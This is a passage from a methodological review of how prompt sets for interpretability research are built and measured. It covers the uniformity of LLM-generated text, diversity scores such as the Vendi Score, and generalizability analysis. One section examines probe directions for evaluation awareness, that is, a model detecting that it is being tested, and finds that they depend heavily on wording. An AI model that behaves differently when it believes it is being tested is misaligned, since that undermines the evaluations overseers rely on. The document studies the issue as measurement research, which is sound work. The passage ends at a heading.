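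Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reproduced the high similarity within models (0.805 on average) but dispute what it means. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, though they say that this is only a guide to the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also exceeded 0.8. Some of the apparent sameness is therefore just what answers to one question have in common. Some is left over, since pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often. Neither study has a human baseline, so it is unknown whether people would repeat themselves less. (Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one, and suspected that most of the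 crowdsourced answers came from language models.)

A direct count of ideas is easier to interpret than a similarity score. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, so this is close to a worst case. They also tried five rewordings, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the strongest rewordings, the share of classifiable answers using a topic's most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, so asking for originality spread the answers more evenly without clearly adding new ideas.

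A researcher who generates 1,000 prompts with a language model may have far fewer than 1,000 independent examples. Even a contrast set without confounds may cover only a few settings.

Having a different language model write the prompts is only a partial check. *PERSONA* varied the model that wrote its contrasting prompts and reports that the resulting directions still controlled personality well in LLaMA-3-8B, even when a small open model wrote the prompts. This is useful for steering, but it does not establish that the directions were the same. In *Reward Basis Decomposition*, changing the model that wrote the prompts did change the directions. Models can also share writing habits, as the river metaphors suggest, so a direction that stays the same when a different model writes the prompts may still reflect a habit common to both.

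Using a model to filter the texts or judge the results can make such habits harder to notice. If a model associates nervousness with wiping one's palms, it may write stories with that gesture, accept them as nervous, and later score steered output as nervous because it contains the gesture. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that models' scores agreed with people's less well when the answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed with one another. This evidence is indirect because the ratings measured quality, not whether a text shows a concept, but a filter also has to decide borderline cases.

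### Leaked answers that hid an effect

Generated text can also contain mistakes that change a result in an unexpected direction. In Devbunova's test of layout, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote chat messages, and a classifier labeled the rewritten messages as evaluation. The published instructions for the multiple-choice version specify exactly four options, with no solution and no sign of which option is correct. Some of the rewrites still included answer text, such as a filled-in "Answer:" field.

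Before Devbunova removed the leaked answers, the classifier labeled 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. Afterwards it labeled 94–95% that way. For rewrites that were also in a formal tone, the figure rose from 51–68% to 88–91%. The answers had hidden part of the effect of layout. Devbunova does not test why, but real benchmark questions come without their answers, so a filled-in answer makes a rewrite look less like a benchmark. The classifier also reads only the last token's activation, and an answer at the end of the prompt would change that token.

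With the original rewrites, Devbunova might have reported that layout misleads the classifier somewhat more than half the time, and the number would not have looked wrong. Researchers tend to look for artefacts when a result is suspiciously strong, but this artefact made the result weaker.

Another step in the pipeline could have affected the result. A model first selected the chat messages that suited one of three benchmarks, and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote only those. The rewritten messages were therefore closer in content to exam questions than ordinary chat is. This probably explains little of the result, because the classifier rarely misclassified formal rewrites of the same messages without the benchmark layout. But such a filter changes which population the prompts represent, even when every prompt that passes is good.

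### What a similarity filter let through

Karne's study gives an unusually complete record of what an automatic filter misses. It tested whether feature labels hold across languages and scripts, which required sentences with the same meaning in different words. Karne took 300 English sentences with professional translations into Serbian and Russian. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased the English sentences and translated the paraphrases into the other two languages. The detailed instructions prohibited, for example, changing "sometimes" to "often" or "may" to "will".

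Karne used LaBSE, a multilingual embedding model, as the filter and had the language model regenerate any text with a similarity score below 0.80. Two native speakers per language then checked whether each remaining paraphrase kept the original meaning and read naturally, and corrected any that failed on either point.

| | English | Russian | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed more than one attempt to pass the filter | 32.3% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
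| Mean similarity score | 0.937 | 0.927 | 0.919 |
| Accepted unchanged by native speakers | 96.0% | 90.7% | 70.7% |
| Corrected for meaning | 11 | 10 | 74 |
| Corrected only for naturalness | 1 | 18 | 14 |

Nearly a quarter of the Serbian paraphrases had the wrong meaning, far more than in any other language, although all of them had passed the filter. The first two rows show little sign of this problem. Serbian paraphrases passed on the first attempt 98% of the time, and their mean score was only 0.018 below that of English. The pass rates are not strictly comparable, because the Serbian texts were translations of English paraphrases that had already passed.

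The median correction changed one word in English and two or three in Serbian, which suggests why a similarity threshold can miss these errors. Changing "approve" to "reject" reverses the meaning of a sentence about a budget vote, but an embedding model may still score the two versions as close because the other words are the same. A similarity threshold is better at catching a paraphrase that is off topic than one with a wrong number or a missing negation.

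Human checking also has limits. The two Serbian validators both judged the same 100 sentences and agreed on whether to accept or correct 77 of them. Karne took a correction from either validator, and 37 of these sentences were corrected, compared with 51 of the 200 (about 26%) that only one validator read. The Russian figures show the same pattern, but the English ones do not and involve very few corrections. A second reader for every Serbian sentence would probably have lowered the 70.7% acceptance rate further. Karne says the Serbian validators disagreed mostly about whether a borderline paraphrase needed a small fix.

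In Karne's main analyses, accepted and corrected paraphrases gave similar results, so the errors that the filter missed probably did little harm there. The same errors would matter much more in a contrast set for truth or negation, where one wrong word can put a sentence in the wrong class.

### One author's habits or one model's

Handcrafted sets are small enough for people to read. Anyone can go through the 32 prompts of Heidari and colleagues in a few minutes and object to one of them. But results from so few examples are noisy, which makes it hard to tell an author's habit from chance. Large generated sets give less noisy results, but the writer's habits can be more misleading there, because a direction that comes out the same every time looks trustworthy.

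Handcrafted sets may also provide better replications. Researchers who write their own prompts will probably have different habits, so if their directions agree, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of the prompts. But groups that use the same model to write their prompts may repeat each other's confounds without knowing it.

However, a model's writing habits are easier to study and change than a person's. A researcher can count phrases across thousands of generated texts, reword the instruction and generate the set again, but a human author can't rewrite the same 16 pairs as a different person. Human writing also has confounds, and the generated rewrites in Devbunova's data exposed one.

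Generated text suits designs that cross many topics with many concepts, which would be impractical to write by hand. Handcrafted prompts are safer when the concept depends on one or two words, or when the model writes the language badly. The two can also be combined, and Karne proposes using the 300 human-checked sentences as a reference to measure how reliable fully automatic generation is.

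## Measuring how diverse a prompt set is

The number of prompts in a set is a poor guide to how much they differ, so researchers who study generated text have developed diversity scores. Each score compares texts by their words, grammar, meaning, or the activity they produce in a model. A set can vary in one of these respects and be almost uniform in another. For example, a hundred paraphrases of a single question vary in wording but share one meaning. A hundred arithmetic questions that differ only in their numbers all have the same sentence pattern, even though each has a different meaning.

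### Words

The simplest score counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, describe the standard version as the number of distinct n-grams divided by the total number, and credit it to work by Li and colleagues from 2016. The prompts "Is 7 prime?", "Is 9 prime?" and "Is 11 prime?" contain nine words, of which five are distinct, so the score for single words is 0.56. They also contain six two-word sequences, all distinct, so the score for pairs is 1, the maximum. All three prompts come from one template, but no pair repeats because every pair includes the number that changes. A longer template has longer stretches of fixed text, and the repeated pairs in them would lower the score.

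Zhu and colleagues introduced self-BLEU in 2018. It adapts BLEU, a measure of how many n-grams a machine translation shares with human reference translations. Self-BLEU treats each text in a set as the translation and all the others as the references. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) gives the formula, for a set of *n* texts, as:

self-BLEU = (1/*n*) × the sum, over all texts, of BLEU(text, the other texts)

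A lower value means a more varied set. The running time grows with the square of the number of texts, which is a problem for large collections but hardly matters for a few hundred probe prompts.

A third option is to measure how well the texts compress. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) computes a compression ratio by joining all the texts into one file, compressing it with gzip, and dividing the original size by the compressed size. Since gzip saves space by storing repeated strings only once, a repetitive set has a higher ratio. The ratio is quick to compute and correlates strongly with most of the n-gram scores.

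Length distorts many of these scores. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compares full news articles (452 words on average) with their first three sentences (76 words on average). The full articles have a compression ratio of 2.615 and the openings 2.369, so the same journalists look more repetitive when more of their text is included. Self-BLEU depends less on length. The paper recommends reporting it with the compression ratio and a count of four-word sequences that recur across texts, and always stating the length. Benchmark questions are often longer than casual requests, so the test group in a contrast set could look more repetitive for that reason alone.

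Sometimes only part of each text is relevant. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) checked whether its generated texts copied the examples that had activated a feature. It measured the longest string shared by two texts, counting only strings that ended at the activating token, since later tokens can't affect the activation. Pairs of generated texts were somewhat more alike than pairs of the original examples, but they didn't share long passages.

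Word-based scores don't measure whether two prompts mean the same thing. "Is 7 prime?" and "Does seven have any divisors besides one and itself?" share no words, so all of these scores would rate them as completely different.

### Sentence patterns

Shaib and colleagues use syntactic templates to remove the effect of vocabulary, so the three questions about primes become one repeated part-of-speech sequence. They measure the template rate, which is the share of texts with at least one common template, and the compression ratio of the part-of-speech sequences.

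The template rate is easy to understand but reaches its ceiling quickly. Between TinyStories and SimpleStories it fell by only about a tenth, whereas the number of templates per word fell by more than a third, from 0.026 to 0.016, according to *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*. A test by Shaib and colleagues shows the ceiling more clearly. They had the model OLMo-7B write texts given only a start-of-text marker. With ordinary random sampling, 75.5% of the texts contained a common six-word pattern, and the part-of-speech compression ratio was 5.81. When the model always chose the most probable next token, the template rate could rise only to 100%, while the compression ratio rose to 702.8. A model that always starts from the same marker and makes no random choices should write the same text every time, so the second set was probably one text repeated.

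A template rate for 40 prompts is not comparable with one for 500. The list of common sequences comes from the prompt set itself, and among 40 prompts even a "common" sequence may occur only three or four times.

Part-of-speech scores also don't measure what the sentences are about, and they largely miss layout, such as lettered options. The two prompts in a matched pair, like those of Heidari and colleagues, are deliberately worded alike, so this good design would lower a diversity score for the whole set. Scoring each side of a contrast set separately avoids this.

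### Meaning

Researchers usually compare meanings by turning each text into a vector with an embedding model. The most common score is the mean pairwise distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, averaged over every pair of texts.

This score performed rather badly in a test by Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They collected 21 embedding-based measures and tested whether each responds to three aspects of diversity:

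- **Variety** is the number of categories. Prompts on 50 topics have more variety than prompts on 10.
- **Balance** is how evenly the texts are distributed over the categories.
- **Disparity** is how different the categories are from one another. Exam questions, emails and poems have more disparity than three kinds of exam question.

For each aspect, they built sequences of five sets of 10,000 items in which only that aspect increased, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets in the right order. They did this with artificial vectors and with sentences from Wikipedia, using article topics as categories. Mean pairwise distance did well on the artificial vectors, but its average rank correlation with the true order was only about half as high on real sentences. Graph Entropy, which links the embeddings into a graph and scores the graph's structure, did best on real sentences, with an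 average correlation of 0.88. No measure responded to one aspect alone, so a higher score could mean that a set has more topics, a more even mix of topics, or topics that are further apart.

The results also depend on the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance performed poorly on both variety and balance with one model, reasonably on both with a second, and well on balance but poorly on variety with a third. When Su and colleagues used an embedding model for writing style, the measures could not detect differences in topic. Their sets consist of encyclopedia sentences and are far larger than most sets of probe prompts, so the ranking of measures may not hold for a set of 40 short requests.

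Some measures of similarity in meaning hardly vary from one kind of text to another. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* reports average similarity using BERTScore, which compares texts through their word embeddings. For nine kinds of text, including full articles, human summaries and the summaries of six models, all the averages lie between 0.667 and 0.702. Embeddings can also miss small changes that reverse a meaning, as they did with the Serbian paraphrases that passed Karne's similarity filter. A prompt set about truth or negation may therefore be more varied than its embeddings suggest.

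### The Vendi Score

A mean distance of 0.8 is hard to interpret. Friedman and Dieng's Vendi Score instead gives an effective number, so a set with a score of 5 is as diverse as five completely dissimilar texts. The idea comes from ecology, where researchers describe a population by its effective number of species.

The calculation starts from a similarity function that the researcher chooses, which must give 1 for a text compared with itself. (It must also be positive semidefinite, a technical condition that keeps the eigenvalues below from being negative.) For *n* texts, the steps are:

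1. Fill an *n* × *n* matrix *K* with the similarity of every pair of texts.
2. Divide the matrix by *n* and find its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. They add up to 1, so they behave like proportions.
3. Compute their entropy and take the exponential.

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

An eigenvalue of zero contributes nothing to the sum. If all the texts are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the score is 1. If no two texts are at all similar, every eigenvalue is 1/*n* and the score is *n*.

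Suppose a researcher has 100 prompts, 20 from each of five templates. She counts prompts from the same template as identical (similarity 1) and prompts from different templates as unrelated (similarity 0). With the prompts sorted by template, *K* consists of five 20 × 20 blocks of ones, with zeros everywhere else. Each block contributes one nonzero eigenvalue, equal to its width of 20, which becomes 0.2 after division by 100. The entropy is −5 × 0.2 × ln 0.2 = ln 5, so the score is 5.

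Now suppose that 90 of the prompts come from one template and 10 from another. The nonzero eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is:

−(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325

The score is exp(0.325), or about 1.4. The set contains two templates but is not much more diverse than a set with one.

Average dissimilarity is less informative for sets that are already diverse. It is 0.8 for prompts split evenly over five templates and 0.9 for prompts split evenly over ten, while the Vendi Score doubles from 5 to 10. (These averages include each text's comparison with itself, as in Friedman and Dieng's formula.) Averages can also hide duplicates. When Friedman and Dieng compared programs that generate molecules, average dissimilarity ranked one program among the most diverse, but the Vendi Score ranked it last. Its molecules were mostly unlike one another but included clusters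 of exact or near copies.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family in which each member has an order that sets how much weight rare kinds of text get relative to common ones. The ordinary score has order 1. For the 90–10 split, order 0 counts the nonzero eigenvalues and gives 2, order 2 gives 1.22, and infinite order, which depends only on the largest eigenvalue, gives 1.11. Low orders are useful for checking whether a rare kind of prompt is present at all, and high orders for checking whether a single kind dominates.

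All of these scores depend on the similarity function. With real embeddings, two prompts on the same subject rarely have a similarity of zero. The table shows what happens to the even split over five templates when prompts from different templates have some similarity.

| Similarity between prompts from different templates | Vendi Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 |

The prompts are the same in every row. The last row is realistic, since answers to one question often have embedding similarities around 0.8 even when their ideas differ. A Vendi Score is therefore useful for comparing sets under one similarity function, but a score of 5 means little unless the similarity function is also given. The score is also not an effective sample size, because that depends on how much the measured result varies from prompt to prompt.

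### Overlap between active features

All the scores so far can be computed without the model under study. But the model may process two very different sentences in much the same way, or process a sentence very differently after a change that a reader would hardly notice. Researchers can check for this by comparing the activations that the prompts produce.

Karne uses a sparse autoencoder to measure how diverse a prompt set is. For each text, he records which features are active, meaning above zero, at the last token. The Jaccard overlap of two texts is the number of features active for both, divided by the number active for at least one. If one text activates features 3, 8, 21 and 40 and another activates 8, 21, 40 and 77, they share three of five features, so the overlap is 0.6.

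Karne's 300 sentences and their translations let researchers change one property at a time. Serbian is particularly useful because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. The table gives the average overlap over all 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B. The last column converts each overlap into the number of features two texts would share if each had 15 active features, because Karne chose autoencoders with roughly 10 to 20 active features per token.

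| Texts compared | What differs | Mean overlap | Shared features out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | Script only | 0.73 | 12.7 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 | 11.6 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | Everything except meaning | 0.39 | 8.4 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | Everything | 0.13 | 3.5 |

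These values give a rough scale for judging a prompt set. If the prompts in a set have an average overlap near 0.63, the model responds to them about as similarly as it does to paraphrases, even if they look very different. The 0.13 comes from pairs in two languages and two scripts, so unrelated English prompts could well overlap more.

The scale also depends on the layer and on whether the measurement averages over tokens. The overlap between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase averages 0.39 but reaches 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. When Karne averaged over tokens instead of using only the last one, the four main comparisons kept their order, but their values no longer separated cleanly from those of the baselines. Such a scale would have to be measured again for another model.

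Judging prompts by the representations under study is also circular. Suppose a researcher wants to know how strongly script affects a model's features, and first removes prompts with high overlap to make her set more diverse. She will discard the script variants that activate similar features and keep those that activate different ones, so her result will exaggerate the effect of script. Conversely, if the autoencoder has no feature for lettered options, two prompts that differ only in layout will count as near duplicates, and the score will not reveal a layout confound.

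Feature overlap is still useful for showing whether a change in the text affects the model's features at all. It is safer to use it with a score computed from the text or from another model's activations, although different models may well fail to represent the same differences between prompts.

### Coverage needs a target

Diversity is how much the prompts in a set differ from one another. Coverage is the share of some target that the set reaches, so it is undefined until the researcher specifies the target.

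One way to measure diversity is to check how many features on a list the prompts cover. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses the autoencoder features relevant to a task and counts a feature as covered if the generated data activate it above a fixed threshold. The paper argues that this measures coverage exactly, whereas clusters of embeddings only approximate it. But that follows from defining coverage by features, and does not show that those are the right features to cover.

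*Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) measures the share of all an autoencoder's features that activate at least once as prompts are added. For several first-layer autoencoders, the share passed 99% with roughly 8,000 to 16,000 prompts. It stayed lower at deeper layers, partly because some features are very rare or respond to almost nothing. A single activation gives little evidence of what a feature does, and the paper leaves out features that fewer than 20 prompts activate.

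A claim such as "the model represents being tested" is meant to hold across a population of inputs. A researcher might decide that this one should hold for four languages, three layouts, and both short and long conversations, which makes 24 combinations. If her 100 prompts fall into six of these, they cover a quarter of the combinations, even if their Vendi Score is high.

A cruder method already in use is to count the sources the prompts come from. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied neurons in GPT-2 that help predict a particular word, and the attention heads that activate them. They ran 10,000 prompts from the Pile, a large collection of smaller datasets such as code, books and academic writing, and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. To argue that their findings were not limited to one kind of text, they counted how many of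 the smaller datasets each set of top prompts came from. For 50 neuron-head pairs, the count ranged from two to nine and was most often four.

Counting the source datasets is easy and rules out the worst case, in which all the top prompts come from one source. But a count ignores balance. If 19 of 20 prompts come from one dataset, the count is two and the effective number is only 1.2. Whether a count of four is high also depends on how many datasets 20 random prompts would come from. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the neuron's strongest activations may occur only in specific contexts. Their top prompts would then give a misleading picture of the neuron.

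### Why a diverse set can still mislead

A diverse prompt set can still have the same confound in every prompt. Test prompts on 50 subjects in ten languages could score high on every measure above, but if they all have lettered options and the ordinary requests do not, the direction still partly reflects layout.

The most useful variety is in the confounding property itself, and adding it may hardly change a diversity score. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) trained classifiers to separate true from false statements, then added statements of the opposite kind. Adding "smaller than" comparisons to "larger than" comparisons improved results on other datasets, which have a very different structure. The paper's explanation is that the opposites offset properties that had correlated with truth in the original statements. Since "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences have nearly the same words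 and grammar, most diversity scores would probably rise little with the addition. Adding negated statements about cities also helped, but mostly on other statements containing "not".

Variety can also make a prompt set worse. Friedman and Dieng point out that random noise gets a high Vendi Score, as it does on other scores that only compare a set's members with each other. A generator told to be as varied as possible may write requests that no user would make. Such wording could weaken a measured concept, as it did for truth in the study by Haller and colleagues, but that would not be evidence about ordinary use.

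### Whether diversity predicts generalisation

No published study appears to show that a prompt set's diversity score predicts how well an interpretability finding generalises. The closest evidence comes from training models and from counting datasets.

Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, tested such a prediction for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. They drew 300 training sets with different levels of diversity from pools of generated problems, fine-tuned a model on each, and measured its performance on benchmarks unlike the training data. They compared sets of equal size so that differences in size could not explain the results. Their diversity score, G-Vendi, is the Vendi Score of the gradients, which describe how each example would change a small model's weights during training. At 100,000 examples, G-Vendi's rank correlation with performance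 in mathematics was 0.90, compared with 0.75 for the Vendi Score of ordinary embeddings.

A second experiment shows how the scores can conflict. Jung and colleagues generated one set of mathematics problems from 10,000 seed problems and 100 personas (descriptions of imaginary people, used to vary the setting), and another from 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. The table gives the results for 10,000 examples.

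| Training set | Performance on unseen benchmarks | G-Vendi | Embedding Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many seed problems, few personas | 54.8 | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| Few seed problems, many personas | 38.2 | 51.9 | 24.5 |

The second set scored as more diverse when measured with embeddings, but the models trained on it did much worse. Adding personas to probe prompts could raise their embedding score in the same way without adding the variety that matters.

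This result may not carry over to interpretability. Gradients matter for fine-tuning because they determine what a model learns from an example, but they have no comparable connection to a difference of average activations. A diversity score based on the differences between individual pairs of activations might work better. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering worked better on datasets where these differences pointed in similar directions, which means the datasets were less diverse by this measure. But the finding concerns how well a direction works on its own dataset, and a direction from very uniform prompts could work well there and fail elsewhere.

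*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes classifiers trained on a model's activations to separate correct from incorrect answers. A classifier trained only on TruthfulQA, a popular set of questions, was right on 82.3% of held-out answers from the same set but averaged 54.4% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Training on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task raised average accuracy on those eight to 69.2%, and accuracy generally increased as the researchers added tasks. Training on ten examples per dataset worked about as well as training on 800.

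In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the number of different tasks mattered much more than the number of examples. They counted tasks and datasets but did not compute a diversity score. New tasks change the subject, the layout and the type of answer at once, so the experiment does not show which of these changes helped.

The choice of tasks matters as well as their number. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) studied a model that controls a robot, and trained linear predictors to read from its activations how much of a task the robot had completed. The study trained predictors on every combination of one to nine of its ten tasks and tested them on the rest. Predictors trained on the best single task explained about 39% of the variance in progress on the unseen tasks, compared with 71% for the best pair and about 85% for the best set of eight. These figures are for the best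 combinations, picked after the fact, and results for a given number of tasks still depended heavily on which tasks were included. A similar experiment could test a diversity score directly by computing the score for every combination of, say, three tasks and checking whether it predicts the result on the other seven.

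## How much a result changes when only the wording changes

Diversity scores compare prompts with one another. A more direct test is to reword the prompts, keep everything else the same, and measure how much the result changes. Psychologists have dealt with this problem for over fifty years, because their experiments also use a few words or sentences to represent a much larger class. Their statistical methods apply to probe prompts with little change.

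### Words as a sample

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether people recognise verbs faster than nouns, and times 50 people on 20 verbs and 20 nouns. Researchers used to treat the people in such a study as a random sample and the words as fixed. They allowed for how 50 other people would have reacted differently, but not for how 20 other verbs might have given a different result. The psychologist Herbert Clark criticised this practice in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973).

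In *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) summarise the argument that words have idiosyncrasies, just as people do, and that the analysis has to account for both. If a study tests 50 people on 20 verbs, and several of those verbs happen to be very common, all 50 people will recognise them quickly. Testing another 500 people would make the result more precise but wouldn't show whether it holds for other verbs.

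In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson used simulations to estimate how often tests give false positives when they allow for variation among people alone or among words alone. In extreme cases, the false positive rate was at least ten times what it should have been.

The same problem arises with photographs. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) discuss studies of implicit attitudes in which participants respond to photographs of particular Black and white people. They recommend a mixed model, a regression that treats both the participants and the photographs as random samples and estimates how much each contributes to the variation. Wolsiefer explains that if researchers ignore the variation between photographs, their results generalise only to new participants who see the same photographs.

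In a study that compares language models, the models are like the participants in a language experiment, and the prompts are like the words used to test them. A study that uses only one wording is therefore like an experiment that uses only one verb.

### What 200 prompts from four templates are worth

Prompts from the same template tend to give similar results, so each new one adds less information than an independent prompt would. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same template. If *n* prompts come from templates with *m* prompts each, then:

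effective number of prompts = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If 200 prompts come from four templates, the number of prompts per template, *m*, is 50. If the correlation between results from the same template, ρ, is 0.5, the effective number of prompts is 200 / (1 + 49 × 0.5), or 7.8. The average over all 200 prompts is therefore about as precise as an average over eight independent ones.

The formula follows from splitting the variance of a single prompt's result into a share ρ that comes from its template and a share 1 − ρ that is specific to the prompt. Averaging over all the prompts divides the first share by the number of templates and the second by the number of prompts. Filling the same four templates with more names reduces only the second share, so the effective number of prompts can never exceed 4/ρ.

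| Prompts | Templates | Effective number if ρ = 0.5 | Effective number if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 7.8 | 34 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 8.0 | 39 |
| 200 | 20 | 36 | 105 |
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

If all the prompts share a single template and ρ is 0.5, they provide no more information than two independent prompts, however many there are. A researcher with one template also can't estimate ρ, since she has no other template to compare it with. This matters particularly for circuits, which researchers often find with a single template.

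The right value of ρ depends on what the researcher is measuring. Barr and colleagues give an example with seven cats, which eat one of two recipes in the morning and the other in the evening for four weeks. A cat's large appetite does not affect the comparison, because the cat eats more of both recipes, but a preference for one recipe does. Similarly, a template affects a direction only if it changes the difference between the two groups in a contrast set, so ρ should describe those differences, not the raw activations.

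### Thirty-six wrappers around the same tasks

Noël applied this approach to evaluation awareness. The experiment pairs each of six framings that announce a test with each of six that describe ordinary use, giving 36 pairs, called wrappers. Each framing is a short paragraph. The task text is byte-for-byte identical in every wrapper, so any difference between two directions must come from the framings.

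The core experiment used four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). For each model and wrapper, the procedure was:

1. Compute the difference of means between the evaluation and deployment framings at every layer.
2. Project 400 separate test and deployment prompts onto the resulting direction and compute the AUROC for each layer. (These are the prompts that a bag-of-words model can also separate.)
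3. Take the distance of each AUROC from 0.5, so that 0.7 and 0.3 both count as 0.2, and keep the largest distance over all layers.

The result is one number per model, which earlier studies had treated as the model's degree of evaluation awareness. Noël then correlated this number with the logarithm of model size. The three wrappers in the table have the same evaluation framing, which describes a trial that human supervisors are monitoring, and differ only in the deployment framing.

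| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model that serves requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using the first wrapper would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested, while one using the third would conclude the opposite. The correlation for the third wrapper comes almost entirely from the smallest model, since the other three models have nearly equal scores.

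Over all 36 wrappers, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive values and 15 negative. The framing clearly matters. Five of the six wrappers with the private-chat framing gave a negative correlation, and the sixth gave a positive one within 0.005 of zero. An evaluation framing about certification was also negative in five of six cases. Noël's statement that every deployment framing can produce both signs is true only if the near-zero value counts as positive.

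Correlations over four models are usually unreliable, so the differences between wrappers could be noise. Noël calculates that if the slopes were only noise around zero, the six evaluation framings would still have an 83% chance of producing both positive and negative slopes. Finding both signs is therefore not enough to show that wording has a systematic effect. A better test was to split the 400 scoring prompts into halves and compute every wrapper's slope on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, which corresponds to 0.874 for the full set of prompts, so a wrapper with a rising slope on some questions tends to have one on others. This rules out noise from the scoring prompts, but both halves use the same four models, and four other models might have given the wrappers different slopes.

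### One concept, different directions

The scores differ because the directions differ. Noël measured this on ten models from four families. Two directions from the same wrapper but different task texts were practically identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, while two from different wrappers had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68°. The variance between directions was 27.3% common to all wrappers, 39.9% specific to the evaluation framing, and 31.5% specific to the deployment framing.

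A cosine of 0.37 is far higher than unrelated directions would have in a space of thousands of dimensions. The wrappers share something, which may well include a representation of being tested, but most of each direction comes from the particular texts.

The 0.9995 also needs careful interpretation, because both sides of the contrast contain the same task text. That text largely cancels, leaving the difference between two fixed paragraphs. A single task recovered a wrapper's direction with a cosine of 0.9925. Other kinds of contrast set are less stable. When Noël ran the same test on a published set whose questions vary, a direction from one question had a cosine of only 0.138, and two halves of the set agreed at 0.931. Scherbakov and colleagues also needed many stories before their directions became stable. High agreement between halves can therefore mean that a direction is well measured,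 or only that every prompt contains the same paragraph.

The wrappers still mattered when only the last token's activations were used. The cosine between wrappers was 0.35, slightly lower than when activations were averaged over all tokens, and the cosine within a wrapper was 0.98. This check was useful because averaging could have exaggerated the wrappers' role, since a long wrapper contributes more tokens than a short task.

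### The generalizability coefficient

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, turns such comparisons into a measure of reliability. It starts by writing each score as a sum. For a given model, wrapper and block of scoring prompts (the items):

score = overall average + model + wrapper + items + (model × wrapper) + (model × items) + (wrapper × items) + residual

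The wrapper term is the amount by which a wrapper raises or lowers the scores of all models equally. If the researcher uses the same wrappers for every model, this term can't change their ranking, so it drops out of the comparison. The items term and the wrapper × items term drop out for the same reason. That leaves four variances:

- σ²ₘ comes from differences between the models that persist across wrappers and items. This is what the researcher wants to measure.
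- σ²ₘw comes from wrappers that favour particular models. Averaging over *k* wrappers divides it by *k*.
- σ²ₘᵢ comes from items that favour particular models. Averaging over *n* blocks of items divides it by *n*.
- σ²ᵣ is everything left over, and averaging divides it by *k* × *n*.

The generalizability coefficient is the first variance as a share of all four:

coefficient = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘw/*k* + σ²ₘᵢ/*n* + σ²ᵣ/*kn*)

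It is also roughly the correlation to expect between two studies of the same models that use different wrappers and items but the same number of each. Researchers conventionally aim for about 0.80.

As an illustration, suppose the model variance is 1, the model-by-wrapper variance is 9, the model-by-item variance is 0.5 and the residual is 0.

| Wrappers | Blocks of items | Calculation | Coefficient |
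|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 / (1 + 9 + 0.5) | 0.095 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 1 / (1 + 9) | 0.10 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 / (1 + 1 + 0.5) | 0.40 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 / (1 + 0.5) | 0.67 |

With one wrapper, even unlimited questions hardly help, because the 9 remains in the denominator. Using nine wrappers reduces the 9 to 1. To get above 0.67, the researcher would need both more items and more wrappers.

### The measured values

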